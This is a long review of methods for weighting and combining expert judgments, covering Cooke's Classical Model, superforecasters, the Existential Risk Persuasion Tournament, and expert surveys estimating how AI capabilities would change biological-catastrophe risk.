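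In-sample results do not reliably predict which panels will benefit from performance weighting. Colson and Cooke describe a study of eight experts, "San Diego", in which performance weighting won in-sample but scored less than half as well as equal weighting on held-out questions. The best expert in that study had an accuracy score of only 0.03. "Nebraska" was the only study in which performance weighting lost in-sample, yet it won by a factor of 1.7 on held-out questions. Colson and Cooke suggest that an analyst might choose equal weights for a study when performance weighting wins in-sample but loses on held-out questions. This seems sensible, though with ten seed questions the held-out result is itself shaky.

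### The dispute over leaving one question out

In 2008, Robert Clemen became the first person to ask how well the Classical Model does on questions outside the training set. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others, and scored the new combination on the missing question. Performance weighting won in 9 of the 14 studies he tested, which is not statistically significant. The 14 were not a random sample, and he presented the analysis as preliminary.

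Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng twice applied the same method to more of the database. In 2008, with 28 studies, they found that performance weighting lost some of its advantage on the missing questions but still did significantly better than equal weighting. In 2009, with 40 studies, they found no significant difference between the two.

Cooke's main reply is that leaving out one question is biased against performance weighting. In his example, one expert gives a coin a 0.8 probability of landing heads and another gives it 0.2. The analyst weights each expert by how well their probabilities fit the tosses so far. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts have equal weight and their combined forecast gives each side 0.5.

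Now remove one tail. The remaining tosses favour the expert who expected heads, who gets four times the weight of the other. The combined probability of heads becomes

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

so the combination gives tails only 0.32, and the analyst then scores it on a tail. The same thing happens in reverse with every head. Over ten tosses, this makes the combination look about 100 times less likely to be right than it really is. In general, removing a question raises the weight of the experts who answered it badly and then tests the result on that question.

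The effect is large in real panels because accuracy scores are volatile. In a study of how radioactive material disperses in the atmosphere, with eight experts and 23 seed questions, one expert's weight ranged from 0.41 to 1 depending on which single question was removed.

This is a good objection to treating Clemen's result as evidence against weighting, but it doesn't make nine wins out of 14 evidence in favour. Cooke warned that the bias arises whenever the training set is nearly complete, so a weaker form of it may also affect tests that train on 80 percent of the questions. If so, the 26 wins out of 33 understate the advantage of weighting.

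Cooke's other reply is to question the critics' calculations. Colson and Cooke report large differences between Lin and Cheng's figures and the published ones, and note that Lin and Cheng did not say they had checked their program against Excalibur, the standard software for the Classical Model. Eggstaff's program, which Colson and Cooke used, also contained mistakes, which were found after publication. Colson and Cooke corrected them, and the program then matched Excalibur exactly.

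### Can ten questions tell experts apart?

A more basic objection is that the weights don't measure expertise. In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, Bolger and Rowe (2015) argue that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits because it is hard to construct reliable and valid measures of expertise. A measure is reliable if it would give much the same result on another occasion, and valid if it measures the right thing. A short list of seed questions could fail on both counts. Ten different questions might produce a different ranking of the experts, and even a stable ranking might not carry over to the questions the panel must answer.

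Cooke's own calculations give some support to the point about reliability. He compares an ideal expert with a severely overconfident one, whose 90 percent ranges contain the truth only 60 percent of the time. The overconfident expert has a 24 percent chance of getting the higher accuracy score on five seed questions, and still has a 14 percent chance on ten. It takes 17 questions for the overconfident expert's average score to drop below 0.05. Even 50 questions are not enough to distinguish a mildly overconfident expert, whose 90 percent ranges contain the truth 80 percent of the time, from an ideal one.

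Cooke accepts that ten questions identify only gross differences between experts. He defends the number as a compromise that spares them a longer test, arguing that most panels do contain gross differences. Scores within panels vary widely, so this is a fair answer for separating very bad experts from good ones. It is less convincing for choosing among good experts, where the model can still give one expert twice another's weight because of a single question.

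Cooke (2015) replied to Bolger and Rowe in a paper with the same title, objecting that their evaluation had ignored the extensive public data on expert performance. They answered in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (Bolger and Rowe, 2015), whose subtitle says that only experimental evidence will determine whether differential weighting is useful. They have a point. The public data come from panels whose organisers chose both the experts and the seed questions, and the cross-validation tests use one set of seed questions to predict another. Neither the data nor the tests show directly that the weights improve the answers to the real questions.

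Cooke and colleagues have since tried to test reliability without combining experts' judgments. They test what they call the Random Expert Hypothesis, that differences between experts' scores are noise. For example, some experts might have lost concentration or happened to get questions that suited them.

One test of whether experts differ consistently in skill is to shuffle the answers within each panel. With 15 experts and ten questions, a computer deals the 15 answers to each question at random to 15 imaginary experts, one each. Each imaginary expert ends up with a mixture of real people's answers, so any consistent skill disappears while the answers themselves stay the same. Scoring the imaginary experts and repeating the process a thousand times shows how much scores would vary by luck alone.

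If the hypothesis were true, a real panel would score no differently from a scramble, so its average accuracy score would beat the median scramble in about half of the 49 studies and land in the top 5 percent in two or three. It beat the median in 42 and landed in the top 5 percent in 20. Consistent skill raises a panel's average because it gathers the good answers in a few people, while the others' scores are already near zero and can't fall much further. The scrambles reproduced the lowest scores in real panels less well than the highest, which suggests that consistently bad experts are easier to identify than consistently good ones. Cooke and colleagues estimate that the hypothesis may still hold in about a fifth of the studies. Cooke repeated the analysis with 58 studies and got similar results.

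This is strong evidence that the scores reflect more than question-by-question luck, but it does not show that the differences between experts last. An expert who was tired all afternoon would answer every question worse, and scrambling would mix up those answers just as it mixes up the answers of someone who is always overconfident. The test also doesn't measure whether skill on the seed questions carries over to the real ones.

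Cooke and colleagues also wrongly conclude that rejecting the Random Expert Hypothesis means rejecting equal weighting. They argue that equal weighting could do at least as well as performance weighting only if the hypothesis were true. But even when experts really differ, a short test can measure the differences too poorly for the weights to help. Equal weighting can also do well because it keeps more of the panel's disagreement, as it did for political violence. Cross-validation remains better evidence than a test of the hypothesis for deciding whether to use performance weights.

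### Who has done the testing

Much of this evidence comes from the method's developers. Cooke invented the Classical Model and wrote or co-wrote the analyses of the 33, 49 and 58 studies, as well as the replies to critics. Thomas Mazzuchi, a co-author of the 49-study paper, also worked with Eggstaff on the program that runs the cross-validation. The tests mostly judge success by the Classical Model's own scores. Neither point is a reason to dismiss the results, especially as anyone can reanalyse the public data. Cooke and colleagues cite work by Kevin Wilson and Malcolm Farrow, who used the older data to study dependence between experts and also found that equal weighting did worse. But Wilson and Farrow also worried that an expert's performance might not persist, which partly prompted the scrambling test.

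Hemming, Hanea and colleagues work mainly with the IDEA protocol, but in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements* they applied the Classical Model to forecasts by 58 people of 13 future measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the extent of coral bleaching. The participants had worked in eight randomly assigned groups. Only 23 of the 58 reached an accuracy score of 0.05.

Weighting made little or no difference to accuracy. The median group scored 0.36 with equal weights and about the same with most versions of performance weighting. But the weighted distributions were more informative, and the best versions raised the median combined score from 0.41 to 0.50 or 0.60. Different teams found much the same pattern here and in Cooke's data. Hemming and colleagues call the improvement modest and stress that it is not guaranteed in the next study. Their test was also in-sample,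 so the true gain may be smaller.

How the researchers handled zeros affected accuracy more than the weights did. They replaced experts' zeros with tiny positive numbers to suit the Classical Model. The true answer to two questions was zero, which then fell outside ranges that were meant to include it. When the researchers corrected for this, the median accuracy score rose above 0.53 for equal weighting and for every version of performance weighting.

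Hemming and colleagues also describe practical difficulties. They struggled to find questions about future events on the reef whose answers would appear in monitoring data within three to six months, even though the reef has a substantial monitoring programme. Experts who answer remotely may find the data behind a seed question, as happened in another study. The Excalibur software was also hard to use. Cooke and colleagues think the hardest part is finding analysts who understand the method well enough to explain it to both the experts and the client.

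### Best estimates

Some users care more about a single best estimate than about ranges. The accuracy score doesn't reward an expert whose median is close to the truth, so any improvement in best estimates is a side benefit. Cooke and colleagues did find an improvement. Averaging the experts' medians gave an error 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted pool and 1.46 times that of the equally weighted pool. Of 569 predictions, 94 came within 10 percent of the truth with performance weights and 81 with equal weights.

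Those figures are in-sample, but Eggstaff's tests on held-out questions agree with them. In 74 percent of about 75 million predictions, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one. These predictions are not independent, because they all come from the same 62 studies, reused in every possible split. Averages can also hide failures. In some groups in the reef study, the performance-weighted best estimates were worse than those of the median individual.

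Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, argues that organisers should not combine single-number forecasts at all. The errors in such forecasts appear to be very fat-tailed, which means that huge errors are frequent enough to dominate an average. An average normally stabilises as more people contribute, but with tails this fat it may never do so, because another extreme guess will eventually shift it, and no weighting scheme is likely to fix this. Cooke finds that adding experts to such a panel makes the average worse, as does making the panel more diverse.

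When experts give probability distributions instead, a larger and more diverse panel is more accurate, and Cooke reports that performance weights improve the results further. For an organiser with a limited budget, asking for distributions and pooling them is fairly clearly the first priority, because it costs much less than writing seed questions and brings most of the improvement in best estimates.

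### Weighting experts in information security

*Quantifying information security risks using expert judgment elicitation* (Ryan, Mazzuchi and colleagues, 2012) also applied the Classical Model to computer security, because security managers had a good qualitative sense of risk but lacked sound quantitative data. Two security specialists and two specialists in expert judgment wrote the questions and tried them out on a small group of experts. They then put seed questions and real questions to experts in structured interviews, and used the answers to build probability distributions for the inputs of cyberattack models. Cooke and Mazzuchi both co-wrote the paper, so this was another test by people close to the method. The study set out to show that the method could work in the field, which would not establish that weighted answers about cyberattacks are more accurate than unweighted ones.

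Holm, Ekstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Indicators of expert judgement and their significance*, consider how far to trust different cybersecurity experts. They describe weighting experts by calibration as the natural and state-of-the-art approach where direct observation is difficult, although the lack of observations also makes seed questions hard to write.

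## Whom to recruit, and whether discussion helps

Organisers have to choose a panel before they have any scores for its members, and many panels never answer seed questions. Most organisers therefore recruit by reputation, which they judge from publications, years of experience and colleagues' recommendations.

### Reputation and accuracy

In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested whether reputation predicts accuracy. In six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity rated themselves and one another on how well they would answer factual questions about their subject. Each group then answered five to ten such questions.

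The participants largely agreed on who the experts were. Within workshops, self-ratings and peer ratings correlated at 0.68 to 0.94, even where most people knew each other only from a one-minute introduction. But the ratings did not predict accuracy. None of the correlations between peer rating and error was statistically significant, either before or after the group discussed its answers.

Reputation may still help identify accurate experts. The workshops had only 13 to 25 people each, too few to detect a modest relationship between reputation and accuracy, and in four of the six, the better-regarded people were somewhat more accurate after discussion. But reputation is too weak a guide for picking one expert to rely on.

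Cooke, writing in Resources, also says that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites an earlier test in which Cooke weighted experts by how often the rest of the panel had cited their papers. This did worse than the Classical Model. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, which asked people whether published research findings would hold up when repeated, found no link between participants' accuracy and their education, publications or experience. Accuracy did correlate moderately with numeracy and with self-reported expertise in statistics. The more accurate participants were also more likely to say that a claim lay outside their field.

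Specialists can even be at a disadvantage on their own subject. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, researchers were more optimistic about studies in their own specialty than about other cancer studies. Their forecasts within their specialty were also slightly less accurate, though that difference could be due to chance.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) explain in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* that a good judge has to know the subject, adapt that knowledge to new circumstances and express its limits in numbers. A publication record is mainly evidence of knowing the subject.

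### Superforecasters and intelligence analysts

Organisers can instead recruit people with a record of accurate forecasting. The best known are the superforecasters, who emerged from a tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Five university-based teams competed to predict hundreds of political, economic and military events, most of which resolved within a year. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, gave the title each year to the top 2 percent of its forecasters and grouped them into elite teams. Their accuracy then improved, whereas it would have fallen back towards the average if they had merely been lucky.

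A University of Melbourne team that used the IDEA protocol in the same tournament tried something similar on a smaller scale. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues report in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that the best participants from one year formed a group the next year without knowing that it was special. This group beat the others every year, but not by a statistically significant margin.

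*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Arb Research, 2022) found no study showing that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secret information by 30 percent, a widely repeated claim. The study usually cited for it, by Seth Goldstein and colleagues, covered 139 questions and compared the Good Judgment Project's forecasts with those of a prediction market for analysts. In a prediction market, participants trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the forecast. The project's best method was 34.7 percent more accurate than the market, but that method used ordinary forecasters as well as superforecasters.

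That method also gave more weight to people with better records, more expertise and certain psychological profiles, and then pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 1. When each group traded in its own market, the project's forecasters did about as well as the analysts. The plain average of the project's forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. At least part of the 34.7 percent therefore probably came from how the project combined its forecasts, and nobody knows how well the analysts would have done with the same algorithm.

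Goldstein and colleagues suggested other explanations, including that the project paid its forecasters and that analysts tend to overrate secret information. The analysts could also choose which questions to answer, so some may have been forecasting outside their specialties.

Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the forecasting company Good Judgment, accept that there are no data comparing superforecasters alone with the analysts. They add that, a year later, a market of only superforecasters was about as accurate as the project's algorithm on the same questions. This suggests that superforecasters can do well without the algorithm, but it compares them with the analysts only indirectly and across different years.

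Few studies directly compare forecasters with specialists. In the best one Arb found, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. Only one study, unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters were about 3 percent better. The "dilettantes" in the main experiment of Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* were experts with doctorates forecasting outside their own area, though the book is often remembered as showing that generalists match experts.

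### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts to forecast threats to humanity. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups of only superforecasters or only experts, and finally moved to groups that mixed the two. They could revise their forecasts along the way, and FRI offered bonuses for persuasive arguments.

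According to FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe (the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years) by 2100 and a 6 percent chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. The groups disagreed most about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

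Bridget Williams, writing with FRI, reports that the biology panel had only 14 specialists in biological risk, eight of them graduate students, and that only seven completed the closing survey. Those seven put the chance of extinction from pathogens by 2100 at 1.01 percent, more than 80 times the superforecasters' 0.012 percent. Yet the two groups gave fairly similar answers about specific routes, such as a laboratory leak or the use of a biological weapon. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for each route, or that the experts had other routes in mind. Models of AI misuse mostly need estimates for specific routes, so for them the choice between experts and superforecasters may matter less than the gap in overall estimates suggests.

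The experts were not a representative sample. FRI recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk. About 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and concern about existential risk is common in that movement. About half the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. *The Returns to Science* nevertheless treats the tournament's forecasts as the gold standard for estimating future biological catastrophes, although it acknowledges that the two groups disagreed.

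FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* records that 38 of the 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters had both badly underestimated AI progress on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems achieved a gold-medal performance in July 2025. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts had given the results that occurred an average probability of 24.6 percent, and superforecasters 9.7 percent. For the Olympiad result alone, experts had given 8.6 percent and superforecasters 2.3 percent.

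The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts seem to have expected faster technological progress in both fields, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

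Both groups easily beat educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities.

Combining forecasts mattered much more for accuracy than who made them. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, while the gap between the most and least accurate groups was only 0.18 standard deviations. People's accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with their views on risks by 2100, so the scores can't be used to decide which group to believe about the long run.

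### What discussion changes

IDEA collects private estimates before and after discussion, which shows how people's answers change. In the IARPA tournament, 150 participants in groups of about ten answered at least some of 155 questions, such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before April 2013. Most of those who changed their estimates moved towards what happened. Burgman and colleagues also found that average accuracy improved after discussion in all six of their workshops.

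It is less clear that the discussion caused the improvement. Hanea and colleagues had no control group that answered twice without talking, and people may do better on a second attempt just because they have thought for longer. In two of Burgman's workshops, half the participants saw the other estimates but did not discuss them. Comparing the two halves could have separated the effects, but Burgman and colleagues say only that leaving those people out made no important difference.

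Participants who posted more comments, or who shared and read more material, were more accurate. This is consistent with discussion improving accuracy, but more diligent forecasters may simply both participate more and forecast more accurately.

Participants also gave narrower ranges after discussion, but people with narrower ranges were not reliably more accurate. How active people were in the discussion had little to do with how narrow their ranges were. Hanea and colleagues suspect that seeing other people's ranges, rather than talking, made participants more confident.

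In studies of the Delphi method, too, estimates often converge over successive rounds without becoming more accurate. Gains in accuracy seem to depend on experts seeing one another's reasons as well as their numbers.

Discussion probably helps most when someone has misread a question or lacks a piece of evidence. IARPA's questions were concrete and had answers within months, while those in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament covered the rest of the century. The tournament's participants may have had disagreements about basic assumptions that they could not resolve in a comment thread. One participant recalled that feedback usually took more than a week, and by then they had forgotten almost everything and had to rely on their notes.

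Experts on dangerous capabilities may also be unable to speak freely. The tournament's organisers kept catastrophic risks from pathogens out of the group discussions and asked about them only in private surveys, without written reasons, because written arguments might have spread dangerous information. Hanea and colleagues say it is still unknown whether their results hold in groups whose members guard information or seek status.

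### Consensus or a formula

A discussion can end with private estimates that an analyst combines, or with one distribution that the group agrees on. Williams and colleagues compared the Classical Model with SHELF, the Sheffield method for reaching an agreed distribution, on a panel for a clinical trial of a new test for motor neurone disease. Three specialists answered ten seed questions alone and later answered them again as a group, using SHELF. The analysts scored the results in three ways:

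| | Squared error of median (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Quadratic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best individual | 24.7 | 40.2 | 0.29 |
| Equal weighting | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Classical Model | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |

Williams and colleagues conclude that SHELF did best overall, although the Classical Model gave the best single estimates. One of the three experts gave very different answers from the others on the four questions that asked for a number of people per 100,000 instead of a percentage. After discussion, the experts' views moved closer together. The Classical Model could only account for that one expert's poor scores by giving the expert a weight of zero. Without those four questions, the same expert would have had the highest weight.

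This supports discussion, but only weakly supports consensus. The group answered the questions a second time after seeing everyone's anonymous answers, while the Classical Model used only the first attempts. A fairer test would have asked each expert for a new private estimate after the discussion, as IDEA does, and pooled those. Williams and colleagues also calculated the weights by leaving out one question at a time, a method Cooke considers biased against performance weighting. With three experts, one person's misunderstanding can also decide the result.

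SHELF also produced narrower distributions, which could reflect either better knowledge or overconfidence. On one of the trial's real questions, one expert's individual view leaned towards low values, another's leaned towards high values, and another's was vague. A consensus hides such a split unless the organisers also publish the individual answers. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* recommends reporting the diversity of views, and warns that the share of experts who hold a view may not match the probability that it is right.

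### Weighting without seed questions

Organisers who ask for the probabilities of single events often skip seed questions because they would need so many. In *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) tried to replace seed questions with signs of skill that organisers can observe during the elicitation.

One study compared 21 ways of combining forecasts. Some gave more weight to people who listed more distinct reasons, wrote longer comments, or changed their estimates more after discussion. Others gave more weight to people who gave narrow ranges, scored well on an optional quiz, or used precise figures such as 63 percent instead of 65. Two of the three datasets came from the IARPA tournament. The third came from a 2019 workshop in the Netherlands, where mostly early-career researchers judged whether 25 published findings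 had held up when other scientists repeated the studies. Only this dataset had enough information to test every method.

The choice of method made little difference. On an error scale from 0 to 1, the methods scored between 0.11 and 0.15 on the workshop data, and the differences on the tournament data were even smaller. Weighting by reasons did poorly on this measure, even though people who gave more reasons had been more accurate on average. Hanea and colleagues suggest this was because participants discussed their reasons aloud and did not write them all down. Weighting by willingness to revise came first on one measure of accuracy but was among the worst on the others. Range width looked more promising, as four of the five methods with the lowest error used it.

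The method that performed most consistently took the plain average and pushed it towards 0 or 100 percent, without using any sign of individual skill. With the setting used for the workshop data, an average of 70 percent becomes about 94 percent. This works when the average is usually on the right side of 50 percent, as it was for more than 84 percent of the questions in these datasets. The researchers also chose the settings after they knew the answers. The adjustment could be dangerous for a panel on rare harms, because the same formula turns an estimate of 10 percent into about 0.01 percent.

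Most of the methods beat the simple average and the median, so the signs of skill may be somewhat informative. But Hanea and colleagues are not sure that these signs justify the extra work for participants, and neither reasoning nor willingness to revise has been shown to work well enough to replace seed questions.

Another approach is to ask forecasters what they think the others will say. Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, used these predictions to find skilled forecasters without knowing their past records. A version of their method that also pushed the result towards 0 or 1 beat existing approaches on 500 yes-or-no problems. The method doesn't require anyone to know the answers in advance, but it would still need testing on questions where most experts may share the same mistake.

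### Running the panel

Good experimental evidence supports using more than one expert. In the Great Barrier Reef forecasts, Hemming and colleagues found that the pooled judgments of the randomly assigned groups almost always beat those of individuals. Panel size depends more on custom and on who is available than on evidence. IDEA groups in the IARPA tournament usually had about ten members, and Hemming's team sent 305 personal invitations to recruit its 76 participants.

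Hemming's team also tried to recruit broadly, because it worried that recruiting by reputation produces panels whose members resemble one another in age, gender and credentials. It asked participants to nominate three recognised experts and three people who might have insight but would not normally count as experts. The precaution is sensible because reputation predicts accuracy poorly, but the study did not compare broad panels with narrow ones.

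The advice to declare conflicts of interest also comes mainly from good practice rather than from experiments. Under SHELF, experts declare their interests at the start so that the facilitator can watch for bias. All three specialists on the motor neurone panel had helped develop or study the new test they were judging, and two had helped write the trial's grant application. In a small field, the people who know most about a new technology often built it, so excluding everyone with an interest could leave a panel without the knowledge it needs.

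There is little direct evidence on how paying experts affects their work. Money may keep people working, as one participant in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament said it did, but half the experts in the tournament still left. Paying for accuracy can also distort answers if the scoring rule is badly designed. Arb points out that the rule used to reward many Good Judgment Project forecasters gave them a reason to overstate the chance of events that could happen before a deadline.

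IDEA keeps the final estimates anonymous because people may defer to a senior colleague or defend a position they have taken in public. The reasoning is sound, but none of these studies compared anonymous final estimates with named ones. Complete anonymity, however, makes it harder for experts to question one another and clear up misunderstandings.

The evidence on anchoring is much stronger. In a public survey run alongside the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question used odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, but the institute had not tested this.

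Earlier estimates and past data can also anchor experts' judgments. Hemming's team gave participants such background only where it was public and they needed it to understand the question. SHELF organisers instead assemble the evidence before anyone makes a judgment. Experts on AI misuse have so little data that withholding any of it seems unwise, but organisers can still ask each expert for a private estimate before showing the panel what others have said.

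## Surveys that ask which AI capabilities would raise risk

To help a developer decide which tests to run and which results should cause worry, experts have to estimate how much the risk of a biological catastrophe would change if a model reached a particular result. An estimate of the overall risk isn't enough. At the end of 2024 there was little work of this kind. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found no detailed models or data on how information from a language model leads to real-world harm, and urged researchers to study that link. Two projects from 2025 used expert judgment to estimate it.

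### One test result at a time

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. FRI, which had run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, conducted the study. Participants estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They also estimated it under 13 conditions, each of which supposed that an AI model had reached a particular result in early 2026.

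The 46 experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, attendees of major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think-tank researchers. Of these, 59 percent reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24 percent in biosecurity only and 17 percent in laboratory biology only. More than three quarters had a doctorate. Judged by these credentials, the panel was stronger than the small biology group in the 2022 tournament.

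The median expert's answers were:

| Condition | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to complete a difficult laboratory task | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and screening by DNA suppliers | 0.4% |

The troubleshooting test is the Virology Capabilities Test, whose 322 questions came from virologists' laboratory experience, according to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*.

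The superforecasters gave similar answers. In contrast, Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament generally put biological risks lower than the specialists did. The narrower questions may explain part of the change, since the tournament's two groups had also roughly agreed about specific routes to harm. But the panels had different members, so this is only a guess.

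### Using the answers to choose tests

Answers like these can help an evaluator choose between tests. If experts think one result would multiply the risk by five and another would barely change it, the test for the first result deserves more of the evaluator's time. The chance of getting the result matters too, because a test that no model will pass for ten years, or that every model already passes, won't inform this year's release decision.

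The answers can also help developers set capability thresholds. FRI asked about two levels of capability, AI that enables 10 percent of non-experts to complete the laboratory task and AI that enables 50 percent to do so. If a survey covered enough levels, a developer could see where the forecast risk starts to climb and set the threshold below that point. Murray and colleagues want about five levels of task difficulty for much the same reason.

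A conditional forecast can also be used to estimate expected harm. If the annual risk of an epidemic rises from 0.3 to 1.5 percent and each epidemic kills at least 100,000 people, expected deaths increase by at least 1,200 a year.

The survey separated the candidate tests only roughly. Several other results raised the median forecast about as much as the virology test did. The median was slightly higher if AI matched virologists at answering questions (1.5 percent) than if it enabled half of non-experts to do the laboratory work (1.25 percent). As a ranking of dangers this looks backwards, because success in the laboratory is much closer to the harm. The difference is small and may be noise, but it may also mean that the experts were not estimating the effect of the test result alone.

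### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal estimate

A conditional forecast reflects everything else likely to be true if the condition holds, as well as the effect of the condition itself. A model that could match top virologists in early 2026 would probably also be better at planning and writing code. Rival models would probably be close behind, and defenders would have had less time to prepare. An expert who takes all of this into account will estimate a higher risk than the virology skill alone would cause.

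A developer who wants to reduce the risk might train its model to fail the virology test but leave its other abilities alone. If most of the extra risk came from those other abilities, most of it would remain even though the score fell.

The baseline needs care as well. It is the forecast with no condition attached, so it already allows for some chance that AI reaches the result. For any one forecaster, the answers should satisfy

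P(epidemic) = P(result) × P(epidemic if result) + P(no result) × P(epidemic if no result)

A forecaster who puts the risk at 0.3 percent overall and 1.5 percent if AI matches the virologists can give that at most a 20 percent chance, since a 20 percent chance of a 1.5 percent risk already accounts for the full 0.3 percent. This fits the panel's views, as most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. However, FRI and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

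Only asking the experts again would establish whether the panel's real forecast was 1.5 percent all along. Some of them might accept that figure. But those who expected this result in the 2030s presumably had a much stronger AI system than o3 in mind. On learning that o3 had passed, they could reasonably decide that the test was a weaker sign of danger than they had thought.

A randomised trial avoids part of the problem because it measures the effect of AI access on what people achieve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a later survey built around such a trial. Forecasters predicted that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. The trial could establish the uplift, but the doubled likelihood would still be a judgment, because no laboratory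 trial measures how many people would want to cause harm. After the forecasters saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts, their estimates moved into a notably narrower range. The results may have persuaded them, or they may have moved towards the group.

The survey's encouraging result about safeguards also depends on fairly demanding assumptions. With the safeguards in place, the median expert's estimate of the risk fell from 1.25 to 0.4 percent, removing about nine tenths of the increase over the baseline. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked experts to suppose that companies protected their models against attempts to bypass safety measures, that the most advanced models had to be proprietary, and that major economies required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Governments that had done all this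 would probably have taken other precautions too, and the experts may have attributed the effect of those precautions to the listed safeguards.

### Breaking the forecast into parts

FRI's participants went straight from a test result to an annual risk. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, splits that step into factors. He was also a co-author of the FRI study. His scenario is narrower than FRI's: individuals or groups of up to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. For this scenario,

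expected deaths per year = people with the means × chance of technical success × chance of operational success × share who try that year × chance of an epidemic × deaths if one occurs

Righetti estimated the factors from case studies, data on comparable events, interviews and FRI's survey. He rates the evidence as good for the number of people with the means and for the deaths an epidemic would cause, but poor for technical success, the share who try and the chance of an epidemic. Each factor has a range, and a computer draws random values from those ranges many times to produce a range for the result.

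He then adjusted the factors to match two hypothetical test results. In the first, a controlled trial finds that AI raises the share of science graduates who complete a difficult laboratory task by 10 percentage points. In the second, a panel of judges gives a high score to plans that people made with AI's help. If both happened and nobody added safeguards, the annual probability of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15 percent (90 percent range 0.02 to 1.4) to about 1.0 percent (0.15 to 13).

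This figure is close to FRI's 1.5 percent, but the two are hard to compare because FRI asked about a higher death toll and did not limit the question to lone attackers.

The model's main advantage is that critics can see which assumption to dispute. In the AI scenario, the number of people able to succeed rises about elevenfold, but the risk rises only about sevenfold because most of the newcomers belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try. He also assumes that the share who try doubles within those groups, so part of the sevenfold rise comes from a judgment about motives, which no capability test could confirm.

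A survey that asks about test results one at a time can miss how abilities combine. If one ability doubles one factor in the model and a second ability doubles another, an AI with both abilities quadruples the risk. Righetti warns that ignoring such interactions could lead to a large underestimate.

To check his numbers, Righetti recruited six subject experts and five superforecasters and advised them to spend about five hours on the task. He paid the experts $1,000 each and the superforecasters $400. They gave a 5th and a 95th percentile for each factor, saw the model's resulting estimate, and then gave their own, which could differ. They could revise their answers after reading a summary of the group's answers and reasons. Their median estimate of the annual risk was 0.1 percent at baseline and 0.6 percent in the AI scenario, a little below Righetti's figures.

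This agreement is weaker support than it appears. The reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's estimates and reasoning, and he accepts that this could have anchored them. FRI had also recommended the five superforecasters because they had answered its earlier survey well, and the model already used that survey as evidence. Righetti did look for experts whose published views differed, which helps, but a convenience sample of six people cannot represent the field.

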